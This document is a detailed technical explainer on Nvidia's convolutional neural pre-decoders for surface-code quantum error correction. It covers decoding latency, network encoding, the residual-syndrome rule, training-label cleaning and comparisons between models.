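Suppose N_par decoders run at once and each takes T_DEC to decode a window. Two passes take 2T_DEC and settle N_par(n_com + n_W) rounds, where n_com is the number of rounds that a window commits in the first pass and n_W is the number that it covers in the second. To avoid a backlog, the machine must not measure more rounds than this in the meantime. Chamberland and colleagues write the condition as

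N_par ≥ 2T_DEC / ((T_l + T_s)(n_com + n_W))

Skoric and colleagues put only the round time T_s in the denominator and count communication as part of the decoding time. Their formula is safer because, in Nvidia's version, a slower connection reduces the number of decoders required, even though new rounds keep arriving every T_s.

At d = 13 and p = 0.006, Chamberland and colleagues calculate that uncorrelated PyMatching needs 8 parallel decoders, or 5 with the faster variant of their smallest network in front of it. Both counts are consistent with blocks of 13 rounds and T_l + T_s of about 1.25 microseconds. Adding the network halves the time per block, so the requirement drops from just under 8 to just over 4, which rounds up to 5. If this is how they obtained the counts, they left out the time spent on buffers. Full 39-round windows would raise the requirements to about 12 and 6, still a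 saving of about half, assuming that decoding time is proportional to the number of rounds. These figures are for a single logical qubit, so a large machine would need thousands of decoders either way.

### What parallel decoding leaves unsolved

Adding decoders doesn't make any single answer arrive sooner. The last rounds before a T gate still go through two passes in sequence, so the gate waits about 2T_DEC. The total wait for k dependent gates is then about 2kT_DEC, which grows linearly with k instead of exponentially.

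The wait can still be long. In the d = 13 example, PyMatching takes about 130 microseconds per 13-round block, so each gate waits about 260 microseconds. If the 700 million Toffoli gates of a factoring run each waited that long, one after another, the waiting alone would take about 50 hours. Nvidia's pipeline would halve this to 25 hours, and the 10-microsecond reaction time in Gidney's estimate would cut it to two hours.

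Waiting for the decoder also causes errors, as Caldwell, Khazraee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Platform Architecture for Tight Coupling of High-Performance Computing with Quantum Processors*, Nvidia's paper on connecting GPUs to quantum hardware. A logical qubit can fail in any round, including those it spends waiting. If waiting makes up most of a gate's duration, a decoder with a third of the errors per round that takes three times as long doesn't reduce the gate's overall chance of error.

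Skoric and colleagues argue that a machine can avoid most of the delay by using extra logical qubits. An auxiliary qubit holds the undecided correction while the computation moves on to the next T gate, and the machine measures that qubit once the decoder has finished. In their example, decoding would make a computer with 100 logical qubits run ten times slower, but adding nine auxiliary qubits, an increase of 9%, avoids the slowdown. By the same rule, with one-microsecond rounds, the d = 13 example needs about 20 auxiliary qubits with PyMatching alone and 10 with Nvidia's pipeline. This weakens the case for faster decoding of each block, although the estimate assumes that the algorithm performs its T gates one at a time.

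A decoder that is fast enough on average can still cause delays. *TCBP-JOBS* (2026), a paper on a GPU decoder, notes that one slow answer delays every operation that depends on it. PyMatching takes longer on blocks with many detection events, whereas a neural network takes the same time for every block. A neural pre-decoder can therefore make the total decoding time less variable, but some variation can remain because PyMatching still runs after it.

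### Time budgets on different hardware

Keeping pace matters most for superconducting processors, where a round takes about one microsecond. Skoric and colleagues cite experiments with rounds of 1.1 and 0.92 microseconds. According to *Rethink the Role of Neural Decoders in Quantum Error Correction*, reading out and resetting qubits typically takes 500 to 800 nanoseconds of each round, while a gate takes 20 to 40 nanoseconds.

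*Probing the real-time decoding accuracy bounds in trapped ion architectures* (2026) reports that rounds on trapped-ion and neutral-atom machines last from a few milliseconds to tens of milliseconds. *High-Throughput Normalized Min-Sum Belief Propagation Decoding for Quantum LDPC Codes* (2026) cites a stricter target for trapped ions, about one millisecond per round, from work on Google's neural decoder AlphaQubit. PyMatching meets even that target on its own. In the slowest case Nvidia timed, the correlated mode at distance 31 and p = 0.006, it takes 0.27 milliseconds per round. At that speed, f would be 0.27 with one-millisecond rounds and 271 with one-microsecond rounds.

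A faster decoder is therefore of little use on these slower machines, where the spare time is better used for more accurate decoding. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) lists moving atoms, taking and processing images, and detecting lost atoms as the main real-time constraints for neutral atoms. For trapped ions, the usual limit is getting the whole feedback loop to run with predictable timing. Using simulated syndromes, *An Architecture for Real-Time Quantum Error Correction with Neutral Atoms* (2026) measured 0.76 milliseconds for readout and decoding together at distance 7, starting from the end of the last camera exposure.

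### Lattice surgery

The examples so far involve a single patch, but a computation needs patches to interact. If physical qubits can only interact with their neighbours, the standard method is lattice surgery, which measures the joint parity of two or more logical qubits. The machine starts measuring extra stabilizers in the gap between the patches, which merges them. Each new stabilizer's first result is random, but the product of certain results is the parity. After enough rounds, the machine measures the data qubits in the gap, which separates the patches again. In a T gate, a joint parity measurement can replace the CNOT with the magic state.

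Measurement errors can make the parity wrong, which is also a logical error. Repeating the rounds makes this error exponentially less likely, so a reliable operation takes many rounds as well as many qubits.

The merged patch also has to span the space between the original patches. Joining two distance-25 patches that are three patch-widths apart produces a patch 25 qubits wide and 125 long, with five times as many stabilizers as either original. Chamberland and colleagues expect effective distances well above 100. PyMatching's running time grows faster than the number of stabilizers, so decoding such a patch in one piece would greatly lengthen the wait at each gate.

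The remedy is to divide the patch in space as well as time, with buffers around each commit region. Skoric and colleagues calculate that limiting block size in all three dimensions takes four passes instead of two, because neighbouring regions can't be decoded in the same pass. The extra passes add latency, but block size no longer depends on the size of the merged patch, which is one reason Chamberland and colleagues tested nothing beyond distance 31. They estimate that large merged patches may still require hundreds of thousands of GPUs. They have so far used their networks to decode only stored qubits, and leave lattice surgery, which needs additional input channels, to future work.

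## How the neural pre-decoder corrects errors

Nvidia's networks process one block of rounds at a time. A distance-13 block of 13 rounds enters the network as a stack of 13 grids, one per round, and each grid has one position for every data qubit. The network returns a stack of the same shape containing its proposed corrections. Software applies these corrections, works out which detection events remain, and passes the remaining events to PyMatching.

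### What goes into the network

Each position in the stack holds four numbers, called channels. Two of them record detection events, one for X-type stabilizers and the other for Z-type. A stabilizer sits between data qubits, so the encoding has to assign it to one of them. Chamberland and colleagues assign a four-qubit X-type stabilizer to the data qubit at its top left, and a four-qubit Z-type stabilizer to the one at its top right. Along the edges, two-qubit X-type stabilizers go to their upper qubit and two-qubit Z-type stabilizers to their right-hand qubit. In the earlier d = 5 example, stabilizer A is therefore at (2,2) and stabilizer B is at (3,3). A 1 at a stabilizer's position in the channel for its type means it has a detection event in that round.

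A 0 could mean either that a stabilizer has no event or that the position has no stabilizer. The other two channels resolve this by describing the layout. They contain a 1 for each four-qubit stabilizer, 0.5 for each two-qubit stabilizer and 0 everywhere else. This is the layout channel for the X-type stabilizers of the d = 5 patch:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
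| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Row 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Row 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle of the grid has a regular chessboard pattern, and the halves at the sides and the empty bottom row mark the edges of the patch. The edges matter because a single error there can produce one detection event instead of two.

The layout also matters in the middle of the patch. A Z error on the qubit at (3,3) produces one event at the qubit's own position and another at (2,2), diagonally up and to the left. A Z error on the next qubit down, (4,3), produces one event directly above it, at (3,3), and another directly to its left, at (4,2). The network applies the same weights at every position, so it needs the layout to distinguish these two kinds of qubit. When Chamberland and colleagues built an earlier version of the network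 in 2022, they found that this kind of map worked significantly better than one that marked only the data qubits on the edges.

The layout channels also mark the start and end of the experiment. If the machine prepares the logical qubit as 0, the Z-type parities are known in advance but the first X-type results are random, so the encoding sets the whole X-type layout to 0 in the first round. If the machine finishes by reading each data qubit as 0 or 1, it can calculate the Z-type parities from those readings but not the X-type parities, so the X-type layout is also 0 in the last round. The 2022 network used a separate fifth channel to mark the first and last rounds.

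### Convolution and the receptive field

Both released networks consist entirely of three-dimensional convolutions. A filter with a 3 × 3 × 3 kernel takes one position and its 26 neighbours in space and time, multiplies each number there by a weight, and adds up the results. It uses the same weights at every position. The first layer has 128 filters, so it replaces the four input channels with 128 new ones, which the next layer combines in the same way.

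Between layers, each sum passes through a function called GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. Without such a function, all the layers together would amount to a single weighted sum. GELU allows early layers to respond to simple patterns, such as the pair of events from one fault, and later layers to respond to combinations of them.

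The Fast model has four layers, with 4 input channels, 128 channels after each of the first three layers and 4 output channels, which works out to 912,772 parameters. The Accurate model has two more layers in the middle, each with 442,496 parameters, for a total of 1,797,764. Chamberland and colleagues give the same total for the Accurate model but 912,272 for the Fast model, which is probably a slip.

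Each layer with a 3 × 3 × 3 kernel extends the reach of an output by one position in every direction. For layers with kernel widths k₁, k₂ and so on, the receptive field is

R = 1 + Σ(kᵢ − 1)

The Fast model has R = 1 + 4 × 2 = 9, and the Accurate model has R = 1 + 6 × 2 = 13. Each output of the Fast model therefore depends on a cube of 729 positions, extending four rows, four columns and four rounds each way. The Accurate model's cube contains 2,197 positions. Later rounds are as useful as earlier ones, because a new error on a data qubit and a wrong measurement can look the same until the next round.

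### Why a small patch is enough for training

A convolutional network can use the same weights for patches of any size, because a fault produces the same local pattern of events anywhere in the middle of a patch, however large the patch is. A network that connected every input to every output would need different weights for each size, with 8.5 million for a 9 × 9 × 9 block and 14 billion for a 31 × 31 × 31 block.

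The network treats positions outside the block as zeros so that it can produce outputs right up to the edge. Chamberland and colleagues trained each network on blocks as wide as its receptive field, or 9 × 9 × 9 for the Fast model. In a block that small, only the output at the centre has its whole receptive field inside the block. The 2022 team expected this to be a problem and trained its networks, which also had R = 9, on blocks of 13 × 13 × 18. The newer results show no benefit from training on blocks larger than the receptive field, but training on smaller blocks made the network worse at large distances.

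The model card, Nvidia's *Ising-Decoder-SurfaceCode-1-Fast* (2026), gives inconsistent limits on the distance and the number of rounds. It first limits both to at most 9, then allows any odd number from 3 upwards when the network is in use. The second version matches the paper, in which the Fast model decodes patches up to distance 31.

### Error chains that are too long

A chain of Z errors down a column produces detection events only at its two ends. To remove the whole chain, the network has to output a correction for every qubit in it, including those with no event nearby. Each output can reliably identify the chain only if both ends are within its receptive field.

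In this encoding, the two events from a vertical chain of n errors are n rows apart. Each output of the Fast model depends on inputs up to four rows away in either direction. For chains of up to four errors, every qubit's output therefore depends on both events. For chains of five to eight errors, only outputs near the middle depend on both, and for longer chains none do, so the model can't link the two events. The corresponding limits for the Accurate model are six and 12 errors. In 2022, Chamberland and colleagues estimated that a local decoder with receptive field R can correct at most (R − 1)/2 faults, which is four for the Fast model and six for the Accurate model. They warned that a neural network isn't guaranteed to correct all of these.

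Long chains are rare, so most errors are short enough for the network to correct. PyMatching can correct the remaining chains because it processes the whole block. The network removes a larger share of detection events when the physical error rate is lower.

### From corrections to a residual syndrome

The output also has four channels. For each round, two contain proposed Z and X corrections on the data qubits, and the other two contain proposed corrections to the measured results of the X-type and Z-type stabilizers. The surrounding software converts the network's raw scores into yes-or-no corrections. The 2022 network applied a correction when its estimated probability was above 0.5, the best of the thresholds tried. A correction on a data qubit refers only to an error that appeared in that round, because detection events also record changes rather than running totals. The last round,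 when the machine measures the data qubits directly, has no measurement corrections.

The software then updates every detection event. For an X-type stabilizer in round k, let e(k) be 1 if there was a detection event, and let m(k) be 1 if the network corrects the measurement. Let c(k) be 1 if the network puts a Z on an odd number of the stabilizer's data qubits. The residual event is

r(k) = e(k) ⊕ m(k) ⊕ m(k − 1) ⊕ c(k)

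where ⊕ means addition modulo 2, so 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The measurement correction appears twice because one wrong result produces events in two successive rounds. In the first round, there is no m(k − 1). The rule for Z-type stabilizers is the same, with X corrections in place of Z.

Both stages contribute to the final answer, the bit that records whether the logical qubit flipped:

S_L = S_L⁽¹⁾ ⊕ S_L⁽²⁾

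S_L⁽¹⁾ is 1 if the network's corrections flip the logical qubit, and S_L⁽²⁾ is 1 if PyMatching's do. In the examples below, the machine reads the logical phase from the parity of row 3, so each Z on that row flips the result.

In the earlier example, a Z error hit (3,3) between the second and third rounds and produced events on A and B in round 3. If the network proposes a Z on (3,3) in round 3, then c(3) = 1 for both stabilizers and r(3) = 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 0, so PyMatching has nothing left to correct. The correction is on row 3, so S_L⁽¹⁾ = 1, S_L⁽²⁾ = 0 and S_L = 1. The software flips the logical result, which undoes the effect of the real error.

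In the other example, the measurement of B was wrong in round 3, which produced events on B in rounds 3 and 4. The network sets m(3) = 1 for B. Then r(3) = 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 0 = 0 and r(4) = 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 0, so both events disappear. No data qubit has changed, and S_L = 0.

The rule also works when the network makes a mistake. Suppose the error is on (3,3) again, but the network puts its Z on (2,3), directly above. That qubit belongs to A and to another X-type stabilizer, C, which is nearer the top edge. The event on A disappears, the event on B stays, and a new one appears on C. PyMatching can connect B to C with two errors, while connecting each to its nearest edge would take three in total. It therefore returns Z errors on (2,3) and (3,3), or an equivalent pair. The two corrections on (2,3) cancel, which leaves the right one on (3,3). Now S_L⁽¹⁾ = 0 and S_L⁽²⁾ = 1, but S_L is still 1.

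PyMatching can't correct every residual error. With Model 5, the largest of the five networks that Chamberland and colleagues paired with uncorrelated matching, nearly all the residual errors that caused a logical error were strings of more than (d − 1)/2 errors running parallel to the logical operator. Any decoder that looks for the smallest correction would complete such a string instead of undoing it.

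### When the network saves time

Unlike PyMatching, the network performs the same number of calculations however many detection events a block contains. The Fast model performs about 2 billion multiplications for a 13 × 13 × 13 block and 27 billion for a 31 × 31 × 31 block. At distance 21, it takes 1.87 microseconds per round at both p = 0.003 and p = 0.006, while PyMatching alone takes more than twice as long at the higher error rate as at the lower one.

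The pre-decoder saves time overall if

T_pre + T_link + T_match(s′) < T_match(s)

where T_pre is the network's running time and T_link is the time to send the residual syndrome to the global decoder. T_match is the matching time, s is the original syndrome density and s′ is the density after pre-decoding. This assumes that sending measurements from the quantum processor takes equally long in both cases. Chamberland and colleagues leave out T_link because they estimate that it is negligible on Nvidia's hardware.

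At distance 13 and p = 0.003, the Fast model reduces PyMatching's time from 3.38 to 1.32 microseconds per round, which saves 2.06. But the network takes 2.40, so the pipeline is slower than PyMatching alone. At p = 0.006, the saving rises to 6.92 microseconds and the network still takes 2.40, so the pipeline is faster.

A sparse residual syndrome is useful only if the corrections that produced it are accurate. Deleting every detection event would make matching almost instant, but the decoder would correct nothing. The earlier pre-decoders show how hard it is to remove events quickly without losing accuracy.

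### Earlier pre-decoders

*A scalable and fast artificial neural network syndrome decoder for surface codes* (Gicev, Hollenberg and Usman, 2021) had already combined a fully convolutional network with matching. Its network also had four input channels, two for the syndrome and two marking the qubits at the boundaries, and could decode patches of different shapes and sizes. Matching handled errors too large for the network's receptive field.

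*A local pre-decoder to reduce the bandwidth and latency* (2022) describes a pre-decoder that is also meant to reduce the amount of data sent to the global decoder. If the message is a list of detection events, each event needs an address of about 15 bits for a 31 × 31 × 31 block. Removing events therefore makes the message shorter and the matching faster.

Chamberland's team at Amazon's quantum computing centre developed the 2022 network that led to Nvidia's. The team noted that earlier local neural decoders were designed for simpler noise, in which measurements are perfect or faults within the measurement circuit are ignored. The new network used three-dimensional convolutions and was trained on full circuit-level noise, but it had only two outputs, for X and Z corrections on data qubits.

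With only these two outputs, a correct answer can still leave the syndrome as dense as before. Suppose a Z error hits data qubit (3,3) in the middle of round 3, after its gate with B and before its gate with A. A then has an event in round 3, and B has one in round 4. Applying a Z correction in round 3 fixes the data qubit and removes the event on A, but adds a round 3 event on B. PyMatching still receives two events, both on B. Nvidia's networks can also set m(3) = 1 for B, which removes both.

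The 2022 network also sometimes corrected a qubit one round before the error happened. This turns two events into four, with a pair on each stabilizer. The table shows the result of applying the residual rule to each case.

| Case | Events before | Events left by the data correction alone | Events left with measurement corrections too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data error between rounds | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Data error in the middle of a round | 2 | 2 | 0 |
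| Data error corrected one round too early | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Measurement error | 2 | 2 | 0 |

On average, the 2022 network increased the number of detection events, so Chamberland and colleagues added a step to remove leftover pairs of events. One option, syndrome collapse, summed each stabilizer's events modulo 2 over six rounds, so pairs within those rounds cancelled. This also discarded information about when errors happened. It lowered the threshold from about 0.007 to 0.005 and made the method unsuitable for the joint measurements in lattice surgery, which rely on repeated rounds.

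The other option, vertical cleanup, deleted every pair of events on the same stabilizer in consecutive rounds. At p = 0.001 and distance 17, the network and the cleanup together removed nearly 99% of detection events. But some of the deleted pairs can be evidence of real errors. If (3,3) has a Z error in one round and (4,3) has one in the next, B has an event in both rounds. Deleting these events removes the link between the errors, and PyMatching may then choose a correction that flips the logical qubit. With either option, the logical error rate fell with distance d as if the patch had a distance of about d − 2.

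The 2022 network was also too slow for the team's target of about 40,000 blocks per second. An FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, processed 359 blocks per second with a two-dimensional network of similar size. A chip made by Groq for running neural networks processed 1,487 with the 2022 network itself, and the estimated rate with a separate chip for each layer was 5,927.

The 2022 paper suggested a network that corrects the edges of the matching graph, not just the data qubits, to prevent the leftover pairs from appearing. Nvidia's networks do this with their measurement outputs. A measurement correction removes a pair of events only when the network identifies a likely cause, whereas the cleanup deleted every pair. Chamberland and colleagues also changed how they prepare the training labels so that the network learns to place each correction in the right round.

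Other groups have been developing similar methods. In *Fully convolutional 3D neural network decoders for surface codes*, Gicev, Hollenberg and Usman (2025) extended their approach to circuit-level noise and reported competitive accuracy and speed, though their network works only on uniform patches with a chessboard layout. In *Neural Belief-Matching Decoding for Topological Quantum Error Correction Codes*, Menti and Lázaro (2026) added a neural version of belief propagation before matching. Belief propagation is an algorithm that passes probabilities between neighbouring qubits and checks. Their decoder also shares weights across the code, so a model trained on a modest-sized code can decode much larger ones.

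Chamberland and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no earlier neural pre-decoder had made a leading global decoder both faster overall and more accurate. They describe their total decoding time as on the order of one microsecond per round, but their own timings for the Fast model and PyMatching together range from 3.7 to 33 microseconds per round for a single block at distances 13 to 31. They don't test the same network with and without measurement outputs, and Nvidia's networks are several times larger than the 2022 ones and run on much faster hardware, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the measurement corrections.

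## How the networks are trained

Nvidia's training data come entirely from simulations. A network that proposes corrections for individual qubits has to learn from examples that list every error, but measurements on a quantum computer reveal only the syndrome. In a simulation, the software generates the errors, so it can record them along with the syndrome.

### Simulating the examples

For each example, the software randomly selects which gates, idle steps, preparations and measurements fail in a block of rounds, then tracks the resulting errors through the rest of the circuit. An X-type stabilizer detects a Z error on a data qubit because a CNOT copies the error to the stabilizer's ancilla. The CNOT also copies X errors from the ancilla to the data qubit, so a single ancilla fault halfway through a round can leave X errors on two data qubits. Chamberland and colleagues order the gates so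 that these pairs lie perpendicular to the direction of a logical error, where they do less harm.

Because the circuit contains only Clifford gates, the software can track X, Y and Z errors instead of simulating the encoded quantum state, and the effects of several faults add up modulo 2. The code in Nvidia's *Ising Decoding*, the public repository for training and running the decoders, works out in advance which detection events each possible fault causes. To make an example, it picks faults at random and adds up their patterns, which is the calculation s = He from the description of matching. GPUs generate the examples during training and discard each one after use.

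The noise model has 25 probabilities: 15 for the two-qubit errors that can follow a CNOT, three for errors on qubits that idle during the gates, three for errors on data qubits that wait while the machine prepares and measures the ancillas, two for preparation errors and two for measurement errors. In the standard setting, which is the noise model described earlier, all 25 are calculated from p. For example, each CNOT error has probability p/15.

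Chamberland and colleagues trained the networks at p = 0.006, just below the threshold of about 0.007. At this rate a 9 × 9 × 9 block, the size used for the Fast model, contains roughly 30 faults, compared with about five at p = 0.001, so the networks can learn more from each example. The Accurate model has a wider receptive field and trains on 13 × 13 × 13 blocks.

Training runs on eight GPUs for 100 epochs of 67,108,864 examples each, or 6.7 billion in total. Epochs usually repeat the same dataset, but here each one uses new examples, so the network can't simply memorise them. After the first epoch, each update of the weights uses 32,768 examples, half from experiments that test for logical X errors and half from those that test for logical Z errors. A full run makes about 210,000 updates. Nvidia warns that fewer epochs or fewer examples per epoch give worse results.

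The Fast model's card, Nvidia's *Ising-Decoder-SurfaceCode-1-Fast Overview* (2026), gives a total of 6.3 billion training examples, or about 94 epochs. Nvidia may have released the best version from the run instead of the last one. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia releases Ising open AI models* also cites ten times less training data in a comparison with PyMatching. PyMatching needs no training data, so the comparison must be with another neural decoder, but Chamberland and colleagues make no such comparison.

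### The loss function

The network produces a raw score for every possible correction, and a sigmoid function converts each score into a probability Ŷ between 0 and 1. The label Y is 1 if the correction belongs to the recorded answer and 0 if it doesn't. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the binary cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily:

L = −Σ [Y log Ŷ + (1 − Y) log(1 − Ŷ)]

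The sum covers all four output channels at every grid position in every round, or 2,916 terms for a 9 × 9 × 9 block. If the label is 1, a prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, a prediction of 0.5 adds 0.69 and a prediction of 0.01 adds 4.6. Over many examples, the loss is lowest when each output equals the true probability that its label is 1, given the detection events within the receptive field.

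The loss has no term for logical errors or for the number of detection events that remain. It also scores each output separately, so when the same events appear with different labels in different examples, the prediction that minimizes the loss is an average of the labels. An average of two good corrections can be useless. Chamberland and colleagues clean the labels in three steps, largely so that the same events get the same labels.

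### Separating measurement errors from data errors

The data-qubit labels record which X and Z errors appeared in each round. The measurement labels are harder to produce because one faulty gate can both cause an error on a data qubit and make a stabilizer measurement wrong.

To find the measurement labels for a round, the software passes that round's faults through the circuit and records which stabilizers they flip. It then passes the errors left on the data qubits through an extra round with no new faults. The extra round gives the results the stabilizers should have had, given the state of the data qubits. The measurement label is 1 wherever the two sets of results differ.

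The table applies this to three faults from the earlier examples, using the X-type stabilizers A and B, which share data qubit (3,3).

| Fault in round 3 | Flips in the faulty round (A, B) | Flips in the extra round (A, B) | Measurement label (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong measurement of B | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Z on (3,3) before its gates | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Z on (3,3) after its gate with B and before its gate with A | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

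A lasting data error flips the same stabilizers in both rounds, so the flips cancel out and each label depends only on the faults of its own round. In the last case, the network learns from the measurement label for B to make the correction that the 2022 version couldn't make. *Fast and accurate AI-based pre-decoders for color codes* (Olle, Chamberland and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper on another family of codes, uses the same procedure.

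### Moving a fault to the round where it becomes visible

Suppose a Z error hits (3,3) while the machine is measuring the ancillas at the end of round 3. The qubit has already finished its gates for that round, so A and B don't detect the error until round 4. If the software recorded the error in round 3, the procedure above would also give A and B measurement labels of 1 in that round, and the network would have to make three corrections in round 3 to account for two events in round 4.

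Those corrections would remove both events, but so would a single Z correction in round 4. An ordinary error between rounds 3 and 4 produces the same two events and is labeled with that single correction. Without cleaning, the training data would therefore contain the same pattern of events with two different labels.

The software checks each fault separately to keep its label and detection events in the same round. If a fault flips no stabilizer in its own round but leaves an error on a data qubit, the software treats that error as if it had happened at the start of the next round.

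Y errors need an extra step because a Y error on a data qubit can trigger an X-type stabilizer in one round and a Z-type stabilizer in the next. The software splits the Y error into an X error and a Z error and places each in the appropriate round.

When a gate fault also affects an ancilla, the software groups the parts that the same type of stabilizer detects. For example, a fault might put a Y on a data qubit and a Z on the ancilla of an X-type stabilizer. The software splits this fault into a Z on both qubits, which affects the X-type results, and an X on the data qubit, which affects the Z-type results.

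### Choosing one answer among equivalent errors

In the earlier example of a misplaced correction, events remained on B and on another X-type stabilizer, C. Z errors on (2,3) and (3,3) would explain them, but so would Z errors on (2,4) and (3,4). The four qubits form one Z-type stabilizer, so the two pairs have the same effect on the encoded information.

If both pairs appeared equally often in the labels, the network would minimize its loss by predicting 0.5 for all four qubits. Those probabilities would be correct, but the network would still fail to correct the error. Applying all four corrections would leave the error in place because together they form a stabilizer, and applying none would also leave it in place.

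The software therefore always uses the same pair. For two Z errors on a four-qubit Z-type stabilizer, it applies these rules:

- A pair on the left side moves to the right side.
- A pair on the bottom moves to the top.
- A diagonal pair from top right to bottom left moves to the other diagonal.

In the example, the label is always (2,4) and (3,4), so the network can predict values near 1 for those qubits and near 0 for the others. The software also replaces three errors on a stabilizer with the equivalent single error and deletes groups of four. Similar rules apply to X errors and to the edges of the patch. Moving one pair of errors can make another change possible next to it, so the software repeats the process until nothing changes.

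### Equivalent errors in time

Errors in different rounds can also be equivalent. Suppose data qubit (3,3) has a Z error just before round 3 and another just before round 4, which cancels the first. If A and B both give wrong results in round 3, they hide the first error, so no detection events occur and the data qubits end up unchanged. The software can add these four labels to any others, modulo 2, without changing the syndrome or the logical result.

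This is useful when measurement errors hide a data error. If a Z error hits (3,3) before round 3 and both A and B give wrong results in that round, the events appear only in round 4. The original label has three 1s, all in round 3. Adding the four labels cancels these and leaves a single Z correction in round 4. One error just before round 4 would produce the same events and is far more likely, so this is the answer the network should learn.

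The software makes such a change whenever doing so reduces the number of 1s. If the number stays the same, it keeps the version with more of the labels and events concentrated in one round. It repeats this search until it can't remove any more 1s, then applies the spatial rules again, because these changes can create new pairs to move. Chamberland and colleagues also tried a version that handled pairs of errors from a single fault, but got the best results without it.

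Nvidia reports that its data processing substantially improves the networks but doesn't say how much each step contributes. There are other ways to simplify the labels. In *Fully convolutional 3D neural network decoders for surface codes*, for example, Gicev, Hollenberg and Usman trained one decoder on unmodified simulated data and another on modified data.

### Comparing the five networks

Chamberland and colleagues trained five networks that differ in width (the number of filters per layer), depth (the number of layers) and kernel size. Nvidia released Model 1 as Fast and Model 4 as Accurate. The last two columns are for distance 21. The accuracy gain is the logical error rate of uncorrelated PyMatching alone divided by the rate when the network runs before it, both at p = 0.006. Dashes mark figures that Chamberland and colleagues don't give in their tables.

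| Model | Layers | Filters | Kernel | Receptive field | Parameters (millions) | Network time (μs per round) | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Fast) | 4 | 128 | 3 × 3 × 3 | 9 | 0.91 | 1.87 | 1.33× |
| 2 | 4 | 256 | 3 × 3 × 3 | 9 | 3.60 | – | – |
| 3 | 4 | 128 | 5 × 5 × 5 | 17 | 4.22 | – | – |
| 4 (Accurate) | 6 | 128 | 3 × 3 × 3 | 13 | 1.80 | 2.70 | 2.28× |
| 5 | 6 | 256 | 3 × 3 × 3 | 13 | 7.13 | 5.06 | 2.96× |

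Adding layers improves accuracy the most for the extra time it takes. Model 4 has two more layers than Model 1 and takes 44% longer, but its accuracy gain rises from 1.33 to 2.28. Model 5 doubles the width, which takes a further 87% more time and raises the gain only to 2.96. Wider layers are slower because every filter in one layer connects to every filter in the next, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights.

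Widening the receptive field with larger kernels also takes more parameters than adding layers. A 5 × 5 × 5 kernel has 125 weights for each pair of channels, while a 3 × 3 × 3 kernel has 27. Model 3 reaches a receptive field of 17 with 4.2 million parameters, but eight layers with small kernels and 128 filters would reach the same size with about 2.7 million. Model 3 is the slowest of the five at distance 13, and Model 5 is the slowest at distances 21 and 31. Correlated PyMatching is harder to improve on, and the team trained a sixth, much larger network for that task.

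Chamberland and colleagues also trained a version of Model 1 that replaces the GELU function between layers with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and is faster to compute. At distance 21, the change cuts the network's time from 1.87 to 1.72 microseconds per round, but the accuracy gain falls from 1.33 to 0.94, so the pipeline makes slightly more logical errors than PyMatching alone.

### Why training at a high error rate can hurt at low ones

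The table gives the accuracy gains for the two released models at the training error rate and at half that rate. A value below 1 means that adding the network increases the logical error rate.

| Distance | Fast, p = 0.006 | Fast, p = 0.003 | Accurate, p = 0.006 | Accurate, p = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.29× | 1.43× | 1.44× | 1.71× |
| 9 | 1.24× | 1.10× | 1.66× | 1.90× |
| 13 | 1.27× | 0.91× | 1.76× | 1.32× |
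| 17 | 1.29× | 0.84× | 1.98× | 1.17× |
| 21 | 1.33× | 0.70× | 2.28× | 1.31× |

At distance 21 and p = 0.003, the Fast model increases the logical error rate by about 43%. Chamberland and colleagues attribute the weaker results at low error rates to training at high ones. One likely reason is that the relative odds of different explanations for a syndrome change with p. Each extra fault multiplies an explanation's probability by a factor proportional to p, so a three-fault explanation is twice as likely relative to a two-fault one at p = 0.006 as it is at p = 0.003. PyMatching can adjust its weights to the error rate, but the network's weights are fixed and it does not take p as an input.

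Rare mistakes also matter more when the logical error rate is low. In an example from the Ising Decoding repository, PyMatching alone fails in 30 of 10,000 simulated runs of 104 rounds at distance 13 and p = 0.003, or about once in 35,000 rounds. If the network introduced one more failure every 35,000 rounds, it would double the logical error rate but hardly affect the training loss. Chamberland and colleagues write that at larger distances and lower error rates, most failures come from patterns that barely appear in the training data.

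Nvidia found that networks trained on dense syndromes, which higher error rates produce, do better on sparse ones than networks trained on sparse syndromes. Its code therefore scales up a user's noise model for training and keeps the original for testing. For example, if measurements fail with probability 0.003 and every other kind of fault is rarer, the code doubles all 25 probabilities in the model so that the largest becomes 0.006. Users can turn this scaling off. Chamberland and colleagues expect that shifting some of the training to lower error rates would help, and suggest fine-tuning on examples with more of the rare patterns, but they haven't tested either.

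### Learning the noise from syndromes

Scaling up a noise model requires the laboratory to have one, but on a real device the 25 probabilities may be partly unknown or may drift. Chamberland and colleagues therefore built a separate network, with about 1.26 million parameters, to estimate them from syndromes alone. This network does not correct errors itself, but its estimates set the weights for PyMatching and could also provide a realistic noise model for training a pre-decoder.

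The input is many samples, each containing two consecutive rounds from the middle of an experiment. Four convolutional layers detect local patterns in each sample, and the network averages the results over the patch. This produces 128 numbers per sample, regardless of code distance. Three more layers turn these numbers into 25 estimates, which the network averages across all the samples and converts into probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.03.

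The loss uses formulas for the probabilities of the 18 edge types in the matching graph instead of comparing the 25 probabilities directly, because different sets of 25 can give PyMatching the same weights. For example, one type of diagonal edge depends on only four of the CNOT error probabilities. With uniform noise at p = 0.003, each of these is 0.0002, so the edge has a probability of just under 0.0008 and a weight of about 7.1. The loss also includes 43 combinations of linked edges, which correlated matching needs and which help to distinguish noise models that would otherwise look the same.

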